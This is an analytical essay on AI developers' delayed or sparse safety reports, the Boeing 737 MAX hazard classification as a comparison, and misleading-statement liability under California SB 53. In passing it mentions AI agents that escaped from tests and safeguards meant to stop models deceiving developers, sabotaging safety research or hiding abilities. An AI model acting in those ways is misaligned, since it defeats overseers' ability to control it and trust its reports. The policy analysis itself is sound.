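Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he wants the bar for relaxing them to be much higher when a decision is pending, and thinks developers should sometimes follow a rule they have come to regard as foolish, even to their own disadvantage. OpenAI accepted such a disadvantage when it paused work on Astra under its existing Critical threshold, though it had reason to think that rule was right.

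A developer could also report whether its current models would have crossed the old threshold. Readers could then judge its reasons for changing the wording if the models would have crossed it. The developer has lost nothing by the change if they would not. Anthropic partly did this in August when it admitted that its models might give significant uplift. That admission makes the novel-weapons change the hardest of the four to defend, because Anthropic's models may well have met the old wording. Anthropic also made the change shortly before a major launch and explained it in one phrase.

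## Late, thin and missing safety reports

Outsiders could criticise Anthropic's staff survey and its reworded thresholds because the company had published them. When a developer releases a model without a system card, nobody outside the company can check its safety tests or confirm that it ran any. In 2025 OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI each released at least one major model whose safety report was late, thin or missing.

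A late report makes a developer more likely to stand by its denial, because the model is already on sale by the time anyone can object. If critics then find a serious fault in the tests, the developer has to withdraw or restrict the product, which usually costs more than postponing the launch would have. In the decision model, this raises the cost of conceding, so the developer prefers denial at higher probabilities of danger.

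Even a report published on launch day comes too late for outsiders to check it before the launch. METR published its review of Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6 three months after Anthropic had made its decision. But a launch-day report records the developer's evidence and reasoning at the time it decided. A developer that publishes weeks later can adjust its reasons to fit later events, and readers can't tell whether it has.

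### What the companies had promised

In July 2023 Google and several other developers made voluntary commitments to the US government. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised to publish reports on all significant new public models more powerful than the industry frontier. The reports were to include safety tests, including tests for dangerous capabilities as far as a company could responsibly disclose the results. That October, Google also signed up to a G7 code of conduct with a similar promise, according to Nolan and Kahn's *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025).

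Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and 12 other organisations made further promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to assess risks before deploying a model, publicly report its capabilities and limitations, and explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing the risks. They could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit, but should still share those details with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

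Neither text sets a deadline, so a company can publish its safety report a month after release and still say that it has kept its promise. Both also apply only to frontier models, and each company decides whether its model qualifies.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 to developers and to paying users of its Gemini app. Kavukcuoglu (2025) wrote in the launch announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* noted that the announcement never used the word "safety". Within days, Google also gave the model to the app's free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME.

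On 2 April a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was "experimental".

Google published a model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. The card was six pages long, according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google compared the model with its rivals on a dozen benchmarks. Google said it had run tests under its safety framework, but gave no results from them and promised a report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon". It said the model's main safety limitations were that it refused too many requests and sounded "preachy" when it did.

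The dangerous-capability results appeared on 28 April, in a 17-page version of the card, 34 days after people had begun using the model. They showed that it had set off Google DeepMind's cybersecurity alert. By 9 May Google had replaced its first score for AI research with the much higher recalculated one. For the model's first six weeks in public, readers therefore had either no score for this ability or one that was much too low. A longer technical report followed in late June.

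It is unclear when Google ran the dangerous-capability tests. In the April card, Google listed them among evaluations "held prior to release". It dropped those words from the updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* of 9 May and wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had already given it confidence about Gemini 2.5. When a model stays below an alert level, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the threshold.

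Under that policy, Google could have released Gemini 2.5 Pro before finishing the tests. But Google also says that it tests again after an exceptional jump in capability, and its launch announcement claimed "a big leap over 2.0" in coding. By Google's account, the assumption that the model would not reach any threshold turned out to be right. But if the tests came after the release, Google launched the model without knowing that it had used up much of the safety margin in cybersecurity.

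### The letter from British lawmakers

On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Lord Browne, accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promises. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and disclose who its outside testers were and when they did their testing.

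Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. But it also told TIME that it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model on 25 March, so the institute's tests couldn't have affected the decision to release it. Earlier, at the 2023 Bletchley summit, four developers had agreed to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not yet given the institute access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

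PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* argues that Google violated the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, because it published nothing for weeks and its first model card did not mention outside testing. It also argues that Google plainly broke its promise to explain the part governments play, because it did not answer reporters who asked about this directly.

Google has a reasonable defence to the first charge, because companies have no deadline under the Seoul text and are asked to consider outside results only "as appropriate". Its defence to the second is much weaker. In the April update, Google mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them, and it did not confirm the institute's role or name three other testers until August, five months after the release.

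### Labels that postpone a report

Doshi said that Google uses experimental releases to gather feedback from a limited group, and publishes a model card once the product is ready for full launch. That would be sensible for a small trial, but Google had already posted that it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap". Someone planning an attack can also get as much help from an experimental model as from a finished one.

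In April, Google moved Gemini 2.5 Pro to "public preview" and raised developers' usage limits, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in April*. The "Preview" model was the experimental version from March under a new name, according to a footnote in the May card.

Google also said it would publish a full report only "once per model family". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, worried that versions specialised for tasks such as hacking would then have no results of their own. Google did somewhat better than he feared with its next version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, dated 6 May. It updated the card within three days and repeated some of the hacking tests, but relied on the March version's results for the other dangers.

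OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said it didn't need one because it was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI also referred CyberScoop to its framework, which prioritizes models that could plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards don't address. Two days after the GPT-4.1 release, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models that beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, and published safety results for both.

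This is a better excuse than "experimental" because it gives a reason to think the model is safe. If o3 is below a threshold, a generally weaker model from the same company probably is too. But the weaker model could still be better at a particular skill, and the inference depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly. Kahn and Nolan add that OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had tested and found below its thresholds. OpenAI could have addressed this doubt by publishing a page of scores and its reasoning.

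### Five releases compared

| Model | Public release | Report | Dangerous-capability results | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February | Yes | Tested before launch, with further tests before wider release |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April, expanded 28 April | Only from 28 April | "Experimental" release, report to follow |
| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | By 9 April | Little detail | None reported |
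| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | No | "Not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Card dated 20 August | Yes | None reported |

Deep Research's report was late but is the easiest to defend. OpenAI first offered the tool only to Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month (*Introducing deep research*, 2025). It published the system card 23 days later, on the day it extended the tool to people paying $20 a month. OpenAI wrote that it had used the time for more human and automated testing. Most customers therefore got the tool only once the report was available, but Pro subscribers had it for three weeks before the public could read that it was the first OpenAI model rated Medium for cybersecurity.

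Meta published a model card for Llama 4, but Kahn and Nolan found it about as short and sparse as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and AI safety researchers criticised it. Meta had more reason than Google to be thorough, since it can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

xAI launched Grok 4 with an hour-long demonstration in which Musk called it "better than Ph.D. level", as reported in Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). If a model really has expert knowledge of every subject, its biology results are among the first things outsiders need to see. A week later, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found that xAI had published none.

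xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, 42 days after the launch, although TIME reported on 29 August that xAI had yet to release one. The newsletter ailabwatch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, called xAI's first model card disappointing and was harsher about the policy that came with it. For the danger of a model escaping control, xAI's criterion for release was that the model should lie less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. The newsletter objected that this test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic loss of control.

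### Innocent and commercial explanations

Some safety results could help an attacker, and the companies' commitments allow them to leave out sensitive details. But the need to withhold details doesn't explain a delay. Google published its results for Gemini 2.5 Pro 34 days after launch, though it could have published the conclusions at launch without the sensitive parts.

A shortage of staff or time is a more plausible reason. A safety report takes longer to prepare than a table of benchmark scores because experts have to interpret the results and decide what is safe to publish. Yet OpenAI published a report with o3 in the same month, so it was possible to release a model and its report together. Google also had time to add new benchmark results to its launch announcement a day after the release. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and a signatory of the open letter, saw this as a question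 of priorities and asked how much of Google's investment was going into public safety.

If a company has too few people to finish a report by the launch date, it can hire more or move the date. Competition discourages moving the date. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure on companies to be first and fastest had grown. Transformer cites a Wired investigation into Google's habit of rushing product reviews to ship sooner, which reported that several reviewers quit because they felt the company hadn't fully addressed their concerns. Google's trust and safety teams had since added new roles. The innocent explanation, that staff ran short of time, is therefore partly a commercial one, since they run short when the company has chosen an early launch.

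There is much less evidence that companies delayed reports to hide bad results. In *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Google had documented Gemini 2.0 just as poorly, and that the silence was also "bad marketing" because customers want such details. When Google's results appeared, most supported its case. The more alarming reports of that spring, OpenAI's on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4, came out on time. If companies were holding back reports with bad news, those two would probably have been late.

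A missing report should worry outsiders less when reports are often late for ordinary reasons. Suppose 10 percent of new models have worrying results, and companies publish late for 60 percent of those models and 5 percent of the rest (invented figures). A late report then raises the probability of worrying results from 10 to 57 percent. If companies instead publish late for 30 percent of the other models, a late report raises it only to 18 percent. When careful companies are often late, a company with something to hide therefore attracts less suspicion, which gives critics a good reason to object to late reports even when the model is probably safe.

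The release and report dates alone show that the company launched the model before the public could check its safety claim, but not whether tests were missing or the results were bad. In April 2025, Bankston suggested that Google either hadn't finished its safety tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro or was holding back the results until a full launch. The dates fit both explanations, and Google could settle the question by publishing the date it completed each test.

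### Reporting in 2026

Developers now usually publish a safety report with the model. TIME noted in August 2025 that GPT-5 had one on launch day, and Anthropic publishes a long system card with each major release. For Astra in 2026, OpenAI gave its first warning 27 days before the release and its final rating two days before. This let outsiders respond before customers got the model, but two days is too short to repeat a test.

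xAI has changed the most. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November, the day that model came out. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, covers weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation.

The reports still vary widely in detail. Detail is especially important for safeguards, because a company that no longer claims its model is below a dangerous capability threshold is relying on them to keep the model safe. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compared what four developers had published about their safeguards in 2025. OpenAI and especially Anthropic gave a reasonable outline of their safeguards and decent evidence that they were hard to get around. Google DeepMind published almost nothing about its own. xAI wrote that it had "filters" without explaining what they were or how well they worked.

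A report can also become a sales document. xAI writes that the main purpose of its Grok 4.5 card is to detail the model's capabilities and show where it is "most useful". In the card, xAI also promises never to switch users to a weaker model without telling them, which reads like a comparison with competitors whose filters customers dislike.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety report by the time they release a new frontier model. The law defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them, so a developer can no longer exempt one by pointing to a better model of its own. Two days before the law took effect, xAI (2025) updated its safety framework and said that it complied. The timing suggests that the law influenced at least that document. But the law can't explain the whole improvement, because OpenAI's GPT-5 report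 and xAI's Grok 4.1 card came out before it was in force. Public criticism and the knowledge that the law was coming may also have had some effect.

SB 53 has done more about missing reports than about thin ones. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how California is carrying out the law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain that companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The state still has to decide how detailed a company's framework must be. Singer and colleagues also think California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluating models. Until it does, a developer can meet its deadline with a report that the government isn't equipped to check.

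## The Boeing 737 MAX: how a maker classified its own hazard

Aircraft makers also judge how dangerous their own designs are, but they can't sell an airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. One MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on the two planes. In both cases, a sensor gave false readings, and software that relied on that sensor kept pushing the nose down. Boeing had considered what would happen if this software acted by mistake and put the failure in a hazard class that did not require a second sensor.

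Outsiders know far more about this decision than about any decision by an AI developer. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it. They judge Boeing severely, but they quote many of the company's emails.

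### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. In some manoeuvres this tended to push the nose up. If the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, is too high, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the angle of attack got too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

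Each MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on either side of the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight. The US government's accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the consequences in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right on the Indonesian aircraft, flown by Lion Air, and the gap reached about 59 degrees on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still indicated a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds later. It activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

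Boeing already had a more cautious version of MCAS on the KC-46, a refuelling tanker it builds for the US Air Force. That version uses at least two sensors, moves the stabiliser only once per activation, and switches off when the pilot pulls back on the stick.

### Hazard classes and the single sensor

Aircraft engineers classify each possible failure by the worst effect it could reasonably have. The class determines how rare the failure must be, and therefore how much backup equipment the system needs. This table omits a lower class, "minor". The probabilities are the industry's customary limits.

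| Class | Effect of the failure | Limit per flight hour | Consequence for the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Less control, less backup equipment or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | One sensor can be enough |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or serious harm to a few people | 1 in 10 million | One sensor is rarely reliable enough |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | No single failure may cause it |

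Suppose a sensor gives a falsely high reading once in 100,000 flight hours (an invented figure). Software that relies on it just meets the limit for a major failure, but fails 100 times too often to meet the limit for a hazardous one. Two independent sensors would both fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours, so software that acts only when they agree would meet even the limit for a catastrophic one.

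Angle-of-attack sensors do fail, because they stick out of the fuselage where birds and airport equipment can hit them. The House committee cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of these sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment.

Boeing classified a mistaken activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". According to the committee, that rating was too low to require redundant features such as a second sensor.

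### Four seconds or ten

The classification depended on how quickly pilots would react. Boeing assumed that a mistaken MCAS activation would look like a runaway stabiliser, a known fault in which the motor keeps turning the stabiliser by itself. Pilots learn to stop it by cutting power to the motor. The FAA assumed in its guidance that they would do this within four seconds. The House committee reports that an international panel that later reviewed the certification found no studies to support the guidance.

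Boeing had evidence against the assumption from the start. In November 2012 an engineer described simulator tests in which one Boeing pilot, with some teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer asked colleagues whether to class the failure as hazardous, assuming training would make pilots quick enough, or "step up to catastrophic" because some pilots would be too slow.

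Those tests simulated a steep, tightening turn that airliners rarely fly. Boeing classified the failure as major in normal flight. It classified the failure as hazardous in that turn, provided the pilots were trained to recognise it and worked as a team. From 2015 to 2018, Boeing repeated the ten-second finding in six versions of an internal document on MCAS but did not change the classification.

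The tests also made the pilots' job too easy. According to the NTSB, Boeing moved the stabiliser in the simulator as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that could trigger that movement. A falsely high reading from the sensor also makes the control column shake and sets off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The accident pilots had to find the right procedure amid these alerts, and did not react as Boeing had assumed.

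Boeing was relying heavily on its pilots. If the sensor fails once in 100,000 hours and a slow reaction causes a crash, keeping crashes to one in a billion hours means crews can be too slow in only one of every 10,000 failures. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 quick reactions in a row to show this with 95 percent confidence. Boeing didn't have to make this calculation, because FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that crews would respond correctly if, among other conditions, controls and warnings were designed to minimise crew errors. The NTSB cites a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry, which warned that nobody had a method for estimating the probability of human error in a particular design.

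### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It would activate only if the angle of attack and the g-force were both high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

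The version of MCAS that Boeing delivered no longer required a high g-force to activate. According to the NTSB, it activated in manual flight with the flaps retracted when the angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with speed. An aircraft meets the first two conditions on many ordinary climbs after take-off, so a false angle-of-attack reading from one sensor could now activate MCAS.

The official accounts differ on what Boeing re-examined after this change. The NTSB writes that pilots evaluated the hazard again in a motion simulator and that the classification stayed the same. The House committee, citing a presentation Boeing later gave the FAA, writes that Boeing failed to re-evaluate the system or analyse single and multiple failures. Both accounts could be partly right if Boeing repeated the pilot tests without analysing what might trigger MCAS by mistake.

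Boeing staff raised the two problems that later mattered most. In December 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after MCAS had repeatedly countered a test pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft, another asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, "other then the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and over time end up badly out of trim. Participants in a meeting two days later concluded that a false reading was no reason to redesign the system. Boeing's experts and pilots judged that repeated activations were no worse than one, and recorded their reasoning in an email but not in the formal certification documents.

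Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that if the pilot did not counter MCAS, the control column became "too heavy" to move after just two activations. When the FAA reviewed the aircraft for its return to service, it listed reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and repeated MCAS commands as the second.

### What Boeing told the FAA

Boeing maintains that it told the FAA about the change many times, and that FAA staff saw the expanded MCAS operate during test flights. But the international panel found that Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the extension to low speeds.

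The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities, published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* in 2019. In the covering letter, the panel's chair, Christopher Hart, asks whether poor communication helped MCAS evolve from a "relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system" without anyone dealing with the consequences. The panel found that the FAA had followed its rule for modified aircraft, under which a manufacturer need not reassess parts that a change doesn't affect. The panel thought the rule handled separate changes well but not their cumulative effects or the way systems interact.

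As far as the House committee could establish, Boeing never told the FAA about the ten-second finding. No rule required it to. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, did not know about the finding either. When he approved the redesign, he also did not know that MCAS used one sensor and could activate repeatedly.

A few hours after that approval, on 30 March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the committee could not determine whether Forkner knew about it.

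After the first crash, the FAA drafted a review of its oversight of MCAS but never finalised it. The draft found gaps in what Boeing had provided, but no violations of the rules. The committee takes this finding as a sign that the rules were inadequate.

### Disagreements about the crashes

Boeing's critics emphasise the design, while its defenders emphasise maintenance and pilots. Indonesia's final report criticised MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its omission from the manual. The investigators also rejected photographs that a Lion Air mechanic supplied as evidence of the sensor repair, because they showed a different aircraft. On the flight before the accident, the crew cut the power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely, so pilots could overcome the failure.

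Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had contributed, but objected that the Ethiopian investigators had neglected the crew's performance. The Ethiopians also suspected an electrical defect in the sensor, whereas the NTSB thought a bird had probably hit it.

None of this does much to justify the classification. A hazard assessment has to allow for sensor failures, whatever their cause, and for ordinary pilots under stress. On the three flights the NTSB examined, including the one that landed safely, the crews responded differently from one another and not as Boeing had assumed.

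### What Boeing stood to lose

In 2011 Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft. It modified the 737 instead and set out to show that pilots of the previous model would not need simulator training for the MAX. Airlines would then save the cost of that training.

Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million on this contract alone.

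MCAS threatened that goal. In May 2013 Teal listed its effect on the flight controls among the concerns about pilot training. Soon afterwards, a group of employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing function called speed trim. They did so because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact", according to minutes quoted by the House committee. Boeing points out that it kept using the name MCAS and sometimes told regulators that the system was new.

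This is strong evidence that commercial interests influenced how some staff wanted to describe MCAS, but the evidence that they influenced the hazard class is weaker. No email quoted by the committee proposes a lower class to save money, and the committee finds it difficult to know whether Boeing's withholding of information from pilots was intentional deception or poor judgement. The NTSB also found that Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots for all its models and that these assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, so an honest engineer following the usual method could have reached the same class.

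But that method did not require Boeing to disregard its own test pilot's slow reaction. A higher hazard class than the one Boeing chose would probably have meant a second sensor and closer attention from the FAA. The choice is consistent with motivated reasoning, but also with a team trusting a standard assumption too much.

### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part of an airliner, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer. Some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, act for the FAA and check that designs comply with its rules. They are supposed to represent the agency's interests, but Boeing pays their salaries.

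By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans. It had at first kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. It certified the aircraft two months later.

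A whistleblower gave the House committee a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the authorised representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The questions weren't specifically about MCAS, and people who felt pressure may have been more likely to respond. The international panel, working independently, also cited "undue pressures" on Boeing staff doing this work, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).

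One authorised representative agreed to the 2013 plan for describing MCAS, and at least four knew about the ten-second finding but never reported it to the FAA. The engineer who asked about the single sensor was also an authorised representative, whose job was to represent the FAA. He raised his concern inside Boeing, where colleagues dismissed it, but did not take it to the FAA.

In a 2020 draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43 percent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry. The Joint Authorities Technical Review took no position on delegation in general, but recommended making the process less bureaucratic so that important information would get through.

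### The legal aftermath

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA. Prosecutors accused two of its technical pilots of deceiving the FAA's training-requirements group about the expansion of MCAS. The case did not concern MCAS's hazard class. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines, in return for deferred prosecution. Forkner, one of the two pilots, was the only person to stand trial, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

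In September 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had misled investors. Dennis Muilenburg, its chief executive at the time of the crashes, paid $1 million. The commission objected to Boeing's public assurances after the first crash that the MAX was safe, because an internal review had already found that MCAS posed a safety problem the company needed to fix. It also objected to statements after the second crash that there had been no gaps in the certification process. The commission's findings were of negligence, not intentional fraud. Boeing and Muilenburg neither admitted nor denied them.

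The Justice Department reopened the criminal case in 2024 after finding that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal that December. In May 2025 the department agreed to drop the prosecution in exchange for more than $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. The judge dismissed the charge that November, though he criticised the agreement.

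The first criminal settlement and the investor settlement cost Boeing $2.7 billion, almost seven times the largest penalty it could have owed Southwest. Based on these losses alone, Boeing should have preferred to pay Southwest if it thought the chance of incurring them was above about 15 percent ($0.4 billion ÷ $2.7 billion). Its managers evidently thought the chance was much lower. The threat of large losses gives a company little reason for caution if its managers have already concluded from its own assessment that the losses won't happen.

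Boeing also lost the savings. When the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it required MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and activate only once per event, and it required pilots to train in a simulator. The following month, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The MAX investigators were not writing about AI, so the comparison with capability thresholds is an inference from their findings.

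In both industries, the company's own classification determines whether it has to meet expensive requirements. Boeing would have needed more backup equipment if it had classed the MCAS failure as catastrophic, and an AI developer needs stronger safeguards if it concedes that its model has reached a capability threshold. Either classification can also depend on an assumption about people. Boeing assumed that pilots would react in time, and an AI developer may assume that a novice will fail in the laboratory even with a model's help. In each case, the company can justify the classification it prefers without misreporting any measurement.

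The tests can also go wrong in similar ways. Boeing's tests left out the alarms that made the real emergency confusing, and AI developers have tested models without tools that a real attacker would use. Both omissions make the danger look smaller. When results are mixed, a company can treat the unwelcome ones as exceptions. Boeing did this with its slow pilot, and Anthropic arguably did it with the staff who thought Claude Opus 4.6 might replace a researcher. But Anthropic published the original split of answers, while Boeing's finding became public only after the crashes.

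An early assessment can also remain in use after the product has changed. The FAA official who approved the change to the manual had a weaker version of MCAS in mind. AI models also change during testing, and Google partly relied on its tests of Gemini 2.0 when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The problem may be worse in AI, because a better scaffold can make a model more capable after release even if the model itself stays the same. An aircraft maker must at least seek approval for a major design change.

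Aviation also had protections that AI mostly lacks. The FAA could refuse to certify the MAX, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic clear their own models. Boeing could argue that a failure wasn't catastrophic, but it couldn't redefine "catastrophic" to suit its aircraft. Anthropic, by contrast, rewrote its AI research threshold three times in 2026. Boeing made its mistake despite these protections, which suggests that AI developers are at greater risk of a similar one and that a regulator is of limited use if it depends on the company to point out what is new or dangerous.

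However, people study the MAX because two of them crashed, so the case can't show how often companies misjudge their own hazards. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that airliners had recently averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide, and that only one airline passenger had died in the United States in more than ten years. Manufacturers had classified hazards in those aircraft too, often through delegated staff, and most of their judgements were apparently good enough.

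Those judgements drew on decades of experience. Engineers know roughly how often sensors fail, and flight recorders show what happens when one does. The MAX had been in service for 17 months when the first crash revealed the error, and even then the FAA let it fly for another four and a half months. AI developers have no comparable record of failures to help them estimate how dangerous a new model is. If a developer wrongly concludes that a model can't help someone make a biological weapon, the mistake may not become apparent until somebody tries.

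## Legal exposure for misleading statements about model capabilities

Prosecutors and regulators pursued Boeing for misleading the FAA and investors, not for putting MCAS in the wrong hazard class. An AI developer that wrongly denies a dangerous capability could face similar charges, and it is also subject to new laws written for AI. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator had publicly penalised a developer for such a denial. Most current lawsuits against AI companies concern other matters, such as agents that escaped from tests and chatbots that allegedly harmed their users.

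### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most direct ban on misleading statements. It covers "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They may not make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Those with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. Neither ban is limited to system cards, so a statement in an interview or blog post could also break the law.

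SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. It covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight".

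A false denial about biological weapons fits this definition well, but a false denial that a model helps human hackers may not, because the hackers are supervising the attack. The definition doesn't mention AI research. A denial about hacking or AI research could still break the second ban if it misrepresents how a large developer applied its framework.

Both bans exempt statements that the developer made "in good faith", provided they were also "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that deliberately lies fails the first condition. One that sincerely believes a conclusion it was motivated to reach meets the first condition, but may fail the second if its staff rechecked only the alarming results or hurried the testing. California can therefore punish self-deception in principle, but a court would have to decide what counts as reasonable testing, and developers themselves don't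 agree on that.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that makes a misleading statement breaks the law but doesn't face this fine. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, lawmakers amended the bill to cut the maximum from $10 million and add the good-faith exception.

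A fine of this size hardly changes the developer's calculation. The earlier decision model used invented costs of $500 million for conceding and $2 billion for a wrong denial. Adding a guaranteed $1 million fine for a wrong denial lowers the developer's cut-off for conceding from 25 to 24.99 percent. The fines could add up if a court counted each repetition of a statement as a separate violation. A company about to sell shares may also fear the lawsuit more than the fine.

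### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The closest thing to a test of SB 53 came in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had rated High for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the company's framework required at that level. These safeguards are supposed to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

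OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined High cyber ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in GPT-5.3-Codex's safety report. It had concluded from proxy tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked this autonomy.

OpenAI's defence therefore depended on the claim that its model lacked long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove this, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. That admission weakens its claim but helps it legally, because it is harder to show that a company misled people about a conclusion when it told them how uncertain the evidence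 was.

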